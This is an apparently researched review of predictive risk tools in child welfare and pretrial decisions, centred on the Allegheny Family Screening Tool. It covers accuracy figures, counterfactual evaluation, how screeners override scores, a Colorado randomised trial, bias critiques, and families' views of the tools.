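The corrected test put all records for the same child or the same report in either the training data or the test data, never both. A copy of the tool then had an AUC of 0.74. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home scores higher than one who was not, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Flagging the riskiest quarter of cases caught 54% of removals and wrongly flagged 20% of the other children. These figures cover only families that were investigated.

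### The oracle test

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a thought experiment to separate objections about accuracy from other objections. The experiment is to list the objections to a tool, imagine replacing it with an oracle that is always right about whether a person will have the predicted outcome, and see which objections remain. With the oracle, there are no false positives or false negatives, and the fairness standards no longer conflict.

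Suppose a judge is setting bail for a woman accused of shoplifting, and a tool that predicts arrests perfectly forecasts that police will arrest her again before her trial. The judge still doesn't know whether the woman will hurt anyone. She may be rearrested only because she lives where officers make arrests for things they ignore elsewhere. The tool uses arrest as its measure of reoffending, and predicting arrests perfectly doesn't correct the flaws in that measure.

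The judge must also decide whether the risk of a future arrest is a reason to hold a defendant. Chouldechova asked the California courts whether future dangerousness, or the risk of a missed hearing, should count in bail decisions at all. If the only legitimate purpose of bail is to get people to court, a forecast of arrests is irrelevant. The same mismatch arises in child welfare when a county decides which services a family needs by using a score built for screening calls.

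Suppose the oracle predicts that the defendant will miss her hearing. She might be planning to flee, or she might have no way of getting there, and the judge would want to treat these cases differently. A simple points system shows which facts raised her score, but those facts are only correlated with missing hearings and may have nothing to do with why she would miss hers. The prediction also doesn't show whether a text message or a lift to court would change the outcome.

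The test shows that a vendor cannot answer every complaint by offering a more accurate model. It does not show whether the remaining objections outweigh the benefits of a good forecast, and real tools do make errors.

### How much accuracy is left to gain

In their 2020 brief, Chouldechova and Lum expected AI to add little accuracy to pretrial tools. Many different models predict arrests and missed hearings about equally well, and simple ones using age and past contact with the courts often match complex ones. COMPAS considers more than 100 factors, but in a study they cite, age alone accounted for over half of the score. A large improvement would require new, strongly predictive risk factors, and they doubted that any exist.

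Later evidence mostly supports them. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026) cites work in which a two-factor regression and people with little or no expertise in criminal justice each matched COMPAS's accuracy of about 65%. It also cites a 2023 study in which simple models matched complex ones on pretrial data from Florida and Kentucky. *Machine learning for violence prediction* (2025), a systematic review, lists a study in which a random forest did no better than regression at predicting sexual reoffending. The problem may extend beyond crime, since *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset* (2026) reports poor predictions for hundreds of life outcomes.

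There are exceptions. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, improved on a prison tool that had been in use for over 15 years and narrowed its gaps in error rates between groups. Their models were interpretable, so the gain supports replacing an old tool more than it supports using a complex one. The brief's forecast, which concerned pretrial tools, would have been wrong for the hotline that uses the AFST. When the team rebuilt the AFST with about 800 variables, the best complex model reached an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.74 for the copy of the original and 0.70 for a regression on all the variables.

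According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, there is little field evidence because courts and prisons seldom use advanced machine learning to assess risk. The forecast looks sound for the usual court records but is less certain for text and other rich data, which simple models cannot use well.

Chouldechova and Lum worried more about the data agencies might collect to improve accuracy, including location tracking, social media, facial recognition and even brain scans. If cameras are densest where past crime was highest, the data may reflect where people live as much as what they do. Cameras could also catch minor breaches of release conditions that would otherwise go unnoticed. More people would then count as failures, later models would predict more failure, and officials could cite those predictions to justify more supervision or detention.

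The brief recommends that each jurisdiction test a tool on its own population and keep testing it. For example, a model built before a court introduced a successful reminder scheme will overstate the risk of missed hearings. The 2023 study of Florida and Kentucky supports this advice, since its models transferred poorly between places and needed local retraining. Small counties may lack the data to build their own model, and this is one case where the brief considers machine learning useful, for adapting a model from a larger population. It also recommends follow-up studies of whether the jail population and racial disparities fall after a court adopts a tool.

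### Predicting risk under different decisions

Under American Bar Association standards, judges should choose the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably ensure attendance and protect the public. A single score is little help because it gives the risk without specifying the conditions. In their brief, Chouldechova and Lum mainly propose estimating risk under specific conditions instead, such as how likely a defendant is to miss court with and without a reminder. A judge could then see when a text message might be enough to get a defendant to court without jail.

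Such estimates are called counterfactual because each defendant either gets the reminder or doesn't, and nobody sees the other outcome. *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (Coston, Mishler and colleagues, 2019), which Chouldechova co-wrote, shows the effect of ignoring this in simulated data, where 40% of people would have a bad outcome without help and 4% would with it. About half get help, so the records show a bad outcome for 17%. An ordinary model trained on these records gives low scores to the people whom help has been protecting, and an agency that trusted those scores might withdraw the help.

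The alternative is to train the model only on cases where the agency did nothing. Testing it is harder, because those cases are not typical. For each call to a hotline, Coston and colleagues estimate the outcome without an investigation as:

s + [(1 − T)/(1 − π)] × (Y − s)

Here, s is the model's predicted risk without an investigation, T is 1 if staff investigated and 0 if not, π is the estimated chance that they would investigate such a call, and Y is 1 if the bad outcome followed. For an investigated call, the second part is zero, so the estimate is s. For a closed call, the second part corrects s for the model's error. If similar calls had an 80% chance of investigation, the error is multiplied by five, because this call also stands in for four that staff investigated. The averages are right if either the risk model or the model of staff decisions is right, which is why statisticians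 call the method "doubly robust".

Coston and colleagues tried this on more than 30,000 calls to the Allegheny hotline, predicting whether someone would report the family again within six months. The ordinary model scored better on the usual test, but the counterfactual model scored better on the doubly robust one. If staff investigated the half of calls that the counterfactual model scored highest, they would find 73% of the children whom the county later removed from their homes. With the ordinary model, they would find only a little over half.

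This is good evidence that the usual way of testing can pick the wrong model, but it does not show that the AFST itself was failing. The AFST predicted removal, but Coston and colleagues had to use repeat reports because removal has no recorded outcome when staff close a call. Their better method of testing has therefore relied so far on an outcome that the county had rejected as a poor guide.

The method also assumes that the data include everything that affected both the staff's decision and the outcome. Coston and colleagues think this may be reasonable, since their records include the type of allegation and the screener's own ratings of risk and danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that screeners learn a lot from the call itself that an algorithm never receives. If staff investigate a call because the caller said something alarming, the calls they close are safer than investigated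 calls with similar data, and a model trained on closed calls will underestimate the danger in the investigated ones.

Counterfactual risk also changes the fairness tests. Suppose a school tutors only boys, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to produce more false positives for boys, because the boys it flagged passed with a tutor's help. Coston and colleagues prove that the ordinary and counterfactual versions of a fairness standard agree only under strict conditions. In their experiments, adjusting a model to satisfy the ordinary version sometimes increased the counterfactual disparity.

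### Accurate predictions of an unjust process

Some critics would object even to an accurate tool. David Robinson, then a managing director of the social justice organisation Upturn, told Courtland that "the thing we are accurately predicting might be the imposition of injustice". If police target a neighbourhood, its residents are more likely to be arrested. A tool that predicts this correctly gives the court a reason to treat them more harshly, and the resulting records will become training data for the next tool.

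The political scientist Virginia Eubanks makes a similar case against the AFST in her book *Automating Inequality*. People report black and biracial families to the hotline more often, so bias enters before the tool calculates anything. The county's data also cover families who use public services, so a parent who goes to a public drug clinic leaves a record that a parent with a private therapist does not. In a reply to the county, Eubanks (2018) quotes Erin Dalton, the official who commissioned Chouldechova's audit, as saying "We definitely oversample the poor." Eubanks reads the county's statement as showing that using public services raised the score for 55% of families.

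The American Civil Liberties Union's *How Policy Hidden in an Algorithm is Threatening Families* raises a related concern, reporting that the tool could rate households with a disabled member as higher risk. It adds that the developers could have chosen less discriminatory designs with almost the same accuracy. If so, some of the harm came from design choices rather than a lack of data.

The county replied to Eubanks that poverty "does not negate our responsibility to improve our decision-making capacity" for the children reported to it. Dalton concedes that the data are biased but thinks they can still help protect children. This is a reasonable defence of using some information over none, since screeners could already look up the same records by hand. But it doesn't address the complaint that the missing records belong mostly to better-off families. Chouldechova's audit found no strong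 sign of bias by poverty, but it doesn't address that complaint either. It checked the tool's predictions against whether children were removed from their homes, so if the county removes poor children more readily than others in equal danger, the audit would not detect bias in a tool that does the same.

Better labels would meet part of the criticism. If a court could observe every crime, its tool would no longer be predicting police behaviour, and Robinson's objection would be much weaker. An accurate record of serious harm to children would stop a family's score from rising just because the county removes poor children more readily. Counterfactual estimates would also help by showing where support could replace detention or removal. But even a perfect predictor of serious harm would cover only the families that somebody had reported. No label can show whether neighbours, teachers and doctors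 report poor and black families too readily, or settle what the county should do when it visits a family.

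## How staff use the scores and whether families accept them

A screener at the Allegheny hotline hears what the caller says, which the AFST does not take into account. In GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a researcher describes sitting beside a social worker who was deciding whether to investigate a young couple. A relative had reported a filthy house, cocaine use and a one-year-old left unsupervised, and the parents' records showed past drug problems. Someone sent to check found a clean house, a mother who had been sober for a year and a father who had a job, though he said he was using again. A score built from old records would have included the drug history but not the relative's report or the findings from the visit.

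Chouldechova and colleagues write that the AFST may detect a danger that has built up over years but can easily miss an emergency described in the call, while screeners may catch the emergency but miss the long-term danger. When the county reviewed cases that had ended badly, it found families with several past reports. Staff had a defensible reason for closing each call, yet the full history showed that the county should have stepped in.

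They rule out full automation only until an AI system can assess every risk that matters to the decision, so their argument would weaken if a model could also assess the caller's account.

The county has screeners gather the facts and rate the child's risk and safety on three-point scales before they run the AFST and consult a supervisor. The staff who later visit the family do not get the score, because an ethical review had warned that it could bias their findings. In training, the county told staff that a high score is not evidence that the allegation is true.

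### "Mandatory" investigations that supervisors can cancel

In the AFST's first year, supervisors closed nearly one in four of the "mandatory" calls, those scoring 18 or more, and the rate varied by supervisor. Even at the lowest scores, staff investigated more than a quarter of calls. Their decisions followed their own risk and safety ratings much more closely than the score, and those ratings had no clear relation to the score.

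Chouldechova and colleagues saw no sign that staff were following the tool automatically, as some critics had feared, but they were uneasy about supervisors' overrides, which they found "difficult to explain". One possible reason was that Pennsylvania had just set up a statewide hotline, and county staff handled its calls differently. The model might also have become less accurate in use, in which case the supervisors were right to overrule it.

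The case study warns that if staff ignore a tool, its accuracy and fairness in testing do not carry over to what happens to families. The redesign then under way would have put more pressure on staff by lowering the mandatory cutoff from 18 to 16, so that it covered a quarter of calls.

### When the scores were wrong

A technical fault then let researchers study whether staff could tell a wrong score from a correct one. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, explain that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, including for families' past contact with child welfare. Most of the scores shown to staff were still right or nearly right. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. They used 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, leaving out those that the law required the county to investigate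 and those about families already under investigation.

Staff responded to the tool by changing which calls they investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but afterward they investigated more calls with the highest scores and fewer with low or middle scores.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score was in the mandatory range, before the tool | 58% |
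| Correct score was in the mandatory range, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" | 66% |
| Screen showed "mandatory" by mistake | 57% |

Staff were thus less likely to follow a mandatory flag when it was wrong, although closing the call required a supervisor's approval either way. The difference was larger in the middle of the scale. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The county then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other families it investigated. Staff investigated calls that should have been mandatory at about the same rate even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low.

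Staff were less good at catching scores that were too high than scores that were too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no comparable pattern for overestimates below the top band. Overestimates are the more worrying mistake for a family because they can lead to a needless investigation.

The study is good evidence that experienced staff can work around faulty inputs. They could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before there were scores. The tool didn't list its inputs. A list might have exposed the fault, or staff might have taken it as a reason not to look further. The paper raises the question of whether people hired since would do as well, which remains open.

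The study is much weaker evidence that staff improve on a score that the software has calculated correctly. The recalculated score is still only the model's estimate, so agreeing with it doesn't show that staff have outdone the model. The recalculation is also flawed because some inputs changed when the case itself did, for example when staff later named a different person as the perpetrator. If an investigation prompted the change, the recalculated score partly reflects the decision that the researchers were using it to judge. De-Arteaga and colleagues expected such changes to matter less than the false zeros.

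They found that the share of black children investigated fell slightly, while the share of white children investigated rose slightly. Staff investigated calls in the mandatory range at similar rates in poor and better-off neighbourhoods. The paper concludes that agencies should let staff contradict a tool, since faults like this one are always possible.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

*Better Together?* directly tests whether children are safer when staff can see a score, which the evidence above does not show. Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran the trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, using a tool closely similar to the AFST. Vaithianathan's group built the tool, which predicts the same outcome on the same 20-point scale but has no mandatory range. Teams of about five people discussed each call and were free to ignore the score.

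The trial covered 4,681 children. Whether teams could see a family's scores was randomized by household, and teams looked at the scores in at least 73% of the cases where they could. To measure harm without relying on the agency's own decisions, Grimon and Mills linked the children to statewide hospital records and combined six kinds of visit associated with maltreatment into one index.

The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose scores the team could see (p = 0.046). That is about a ninth of the difference between children who went into foster care and those who did not. Injury admissions were 21% lower, narrowly missing the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, but Grimon and Mills had not preregistered that test or the combined index. They found no significant change in repeat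 reports or removals.

Surprisingly, the teams achieved these gains without following the scores. They investigated the same share of calls with the tool as without it, and were no more likely to investigate high-scoring calls. They seem instead to have become better at recognising which calls they could safely close. Teams that could see a score wrote more in their notes about custody, the other children in the home and what was new since earlier reports. The benefit was concentrated in hard cases, such as those where teams expressed doubt in their notes or talked for more than 15 minutes. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score spared teams the work of adding up a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation.

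The results on disparities are encouraging but uncertain. Without the tool, Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children did worse on the harm index than other children. With the tool, the estimated gaps shrank by at least half, but these reductions are not statistically significant. When teams had no score, Black children were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated. Access to the score cut their investigation rate by an estimated 13 points, but this figure is imprecise because the trial included only about 170 Black children.

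Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favour the algorithm, children's health would probably have been no better than when teams used it to help them decide, and the county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income families. Grimon and Mills expect only modest gains from a mandatory cutoff.

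The trial gives Chouldechova's position mixed support. It supports the 2020 paper's advice to leave staff their autonomy, and is better evidence for that advice than the paper's own. But it casts doubt on the case study's assumption that a tool benefits families only if staff use its scores to decide. It also gives little support to the plan for a lower mandatory cutoff. The Colorado teams decide in groups, unlike Allegheny's screeners, and the trial is not fully independent of the tool's developers because it belongs to a research programme led by Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein.

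Wildeman describes similar habits, based on transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. When they disagreed with a score, they said the algorithm put too much weight on history and left out the context. They did not resist the tool on principle, which suggests that better training or design could still change how they use it.

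### Criticism of the AFST in use

In April 2022 the Associated Press reported on Carnegie Mellon University research on the AFST's early years. The tool had flagged a disproportionate share of black children for mandatory investigation, and staff had disagreed with its scores about a third of the time. A 2023 analysis by the American Civil Liberties Union found higher screen-in rates for black families, as well as the higher scores for households with a disabled member, according to *Incident 502*, an entry in a database of AI failures.

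Allegheny County says the AFST is there "to support, not replace, professional judgment", and supervisors do close many of the calls that the tool flags. But calls in the mandatory range became much more likely to lead to an investigation after the county introduced the tool, so skewed flags would still affect families.

The county's stronger evidence is an evaluation it commissioned from Stanford University. It compares about 31,000 children reported before the tool with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024), the gap between black and white children in investigations shrank by 32%, though this change was not statistically significant. The gap in cases opened after an investigation shrank by 92%. It shrank by only 15% for abuse reports,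 which the county must investigate whatever the score, so the tool may well have contributed to the larger reduction. In a separate study of the county's data, Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the gap in investigations fell by 46% and the gap in removals by 73%.

These findings don't contradict the critics, because the ACLU compared black families with others, while the evaluation compared the county with its own past. A gap between groups can shrink without closing. The comparison over time is also rough, since the later period includes the first year of the pandemic and the county had changed other policies as well.

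The summary also cites the Colorado trial and lists a significant reduction in the racial gap in hospitalisations. Grimon and Mills have since withdrawn the claim that their results on harm gaps were significant, after finding an error in how they ran the test.

The AFST was still in use at the end of October 2026, and the county says it has helped other jurisdictions assess and design similar tools. Grimon and Mills note that some states have held back because of concerns about bias.

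### What families and workers told researchers

The 2018 case study reports that meetings with community groups and families had led to "strong community acceptance" of the AFST. Chouldechova's later research gives reason to doubt that, at least as a description of how families feel about such tools in general.

For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency staff and service providers. Participants were uneasy about algorithms largely because they already distrusted the child welfare system. The paper proposes more transparency and better communication to make people more comfortable. These steps are sensible but may not help much if people object to the agency itself.

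Chouldechova presented this work in her September 2020 talk, using four kinds of justice taken from research on organisations:

- Distributive justice: whether people see the decisions themselves as fair.
- Procedural justice: whether they see the process behind the decisions as fair.
- Informational justice: whether they get enough information to understand a decision.
- Interpersonal justice: whether officials treat them with dignity and respect.

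Calibration and error rates relate mainly to the first of these. A county could get its error rates right and still give a parent no explanation, or one that feels insulting.

In one example from the slides, participants approved of offering young mothers support services such as home visits. But telling a mother that women like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed came across as a threat, and "a 4 in 5 chance" came across as a bigger one. Participants were "wholly opposed to any mention of a statistical tool in this context".

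If an agency explains how it chose the mothers, it may frighten them away from help they would otherwise welcome, but keeping quiet fails the test of informational justice. Chouldechova also warns in her slides that the public may be slow to trust even a reliable tool, and that the problem involves more than complying with the law.

### What they wanted instead

The 2019 workshops, run in partnership with a child welfare agency, asked people about particular design choices. Stapleton, Lee and six colleagues, including Chouldechova, worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use such tools at all (*Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, 2022). They ran seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly parents who had been through the system and people who worked in it.

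Of the 32 participants who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive tools would lead to better outcomes, 5 agreed and 8 were neutral. Only one trusted child protection agencies to make unbiased decisions, while 26 did not. Parents expected more surveillance of poor, black and brown families. One said that after fighting the agency, "now you're gonna have to fight this computer system". Workers worried that managers would blame them if they overruled a score and a child then died. The 2020 paper relies on workers being free to override scores, and this fear could undermine that freedom.

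A few participants thought that a tool might reduce individual bias while larger reforms were under way. Most wanted something else:

- An agency could use its data to evaluate itself, along with its workers, its foster homes and the people who report families. One participant argued that six past cases show six times when the agency failed to help.
- Software could advise teachers, doctors and others who must report suspected abuse on when not to report, and where to send a family instead.
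- Agencies could use predictions to offer childcare, housing or money, though some participants feared that this would bring more families under watch. Allegheny County already has a separate tool of this kind, called Hello Baby.
- Governments could give money directly to families, improve the training and working conditions of staff, or change the law. Some participants wanted to abolish the child welfare system.

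If agencies kept their predictive tools, participants wanted strict limits on their use, regular checks for racial bias, no postcodes or demographic data, and a say for families in the decisions.

The researchers found 13 participants through an organisation for affected parents that trains advocates, and others through contacts in social work. They excluded anyone under 18 and recruited few people who had grown up in foster care, so the study provides little evidence of what the children the tools are meant to protect would want. The participants' views still seriously challenge any claim of public consent. In St. Paul, Minnesota, parents and teachers organised and blocked an algorithm meant to identify children at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

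In their 2022 paper, Stapleton, Chouldechova and six colleagues side with their participants and "argue against current PRMs" (predictive risk models). This position is hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper's defence of data-driven tools, although it concerns the tools agencies have now, and the later paper allows for other uses of data.

Her Simons Foundation lecture was to present recent findings on how the tools affect decisions and racial disparities, and to reflect on what research can do in such a system. The abstract also describes "emerging demands" for the four kinds of justice. It is undated, but probably from 2024 or earlier because it lists her posts at both Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon.

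Several participants in the 2022 study suspected that the researchers worked for an agency or for the tools' developers, and one asked the lead author whether the project would help families or only an academic career. Stapleton and colleagues call such suspicions justified because most earlier research of this kind, including the 2019 workshops, had either helped build algorithms that assess families or relied on a partnership with an agency. Participants suggested that researchers work for families instead, for example by studying how parents have successfully fought an agency's case, or by helping parents' advocates check what the agency says about the parents.
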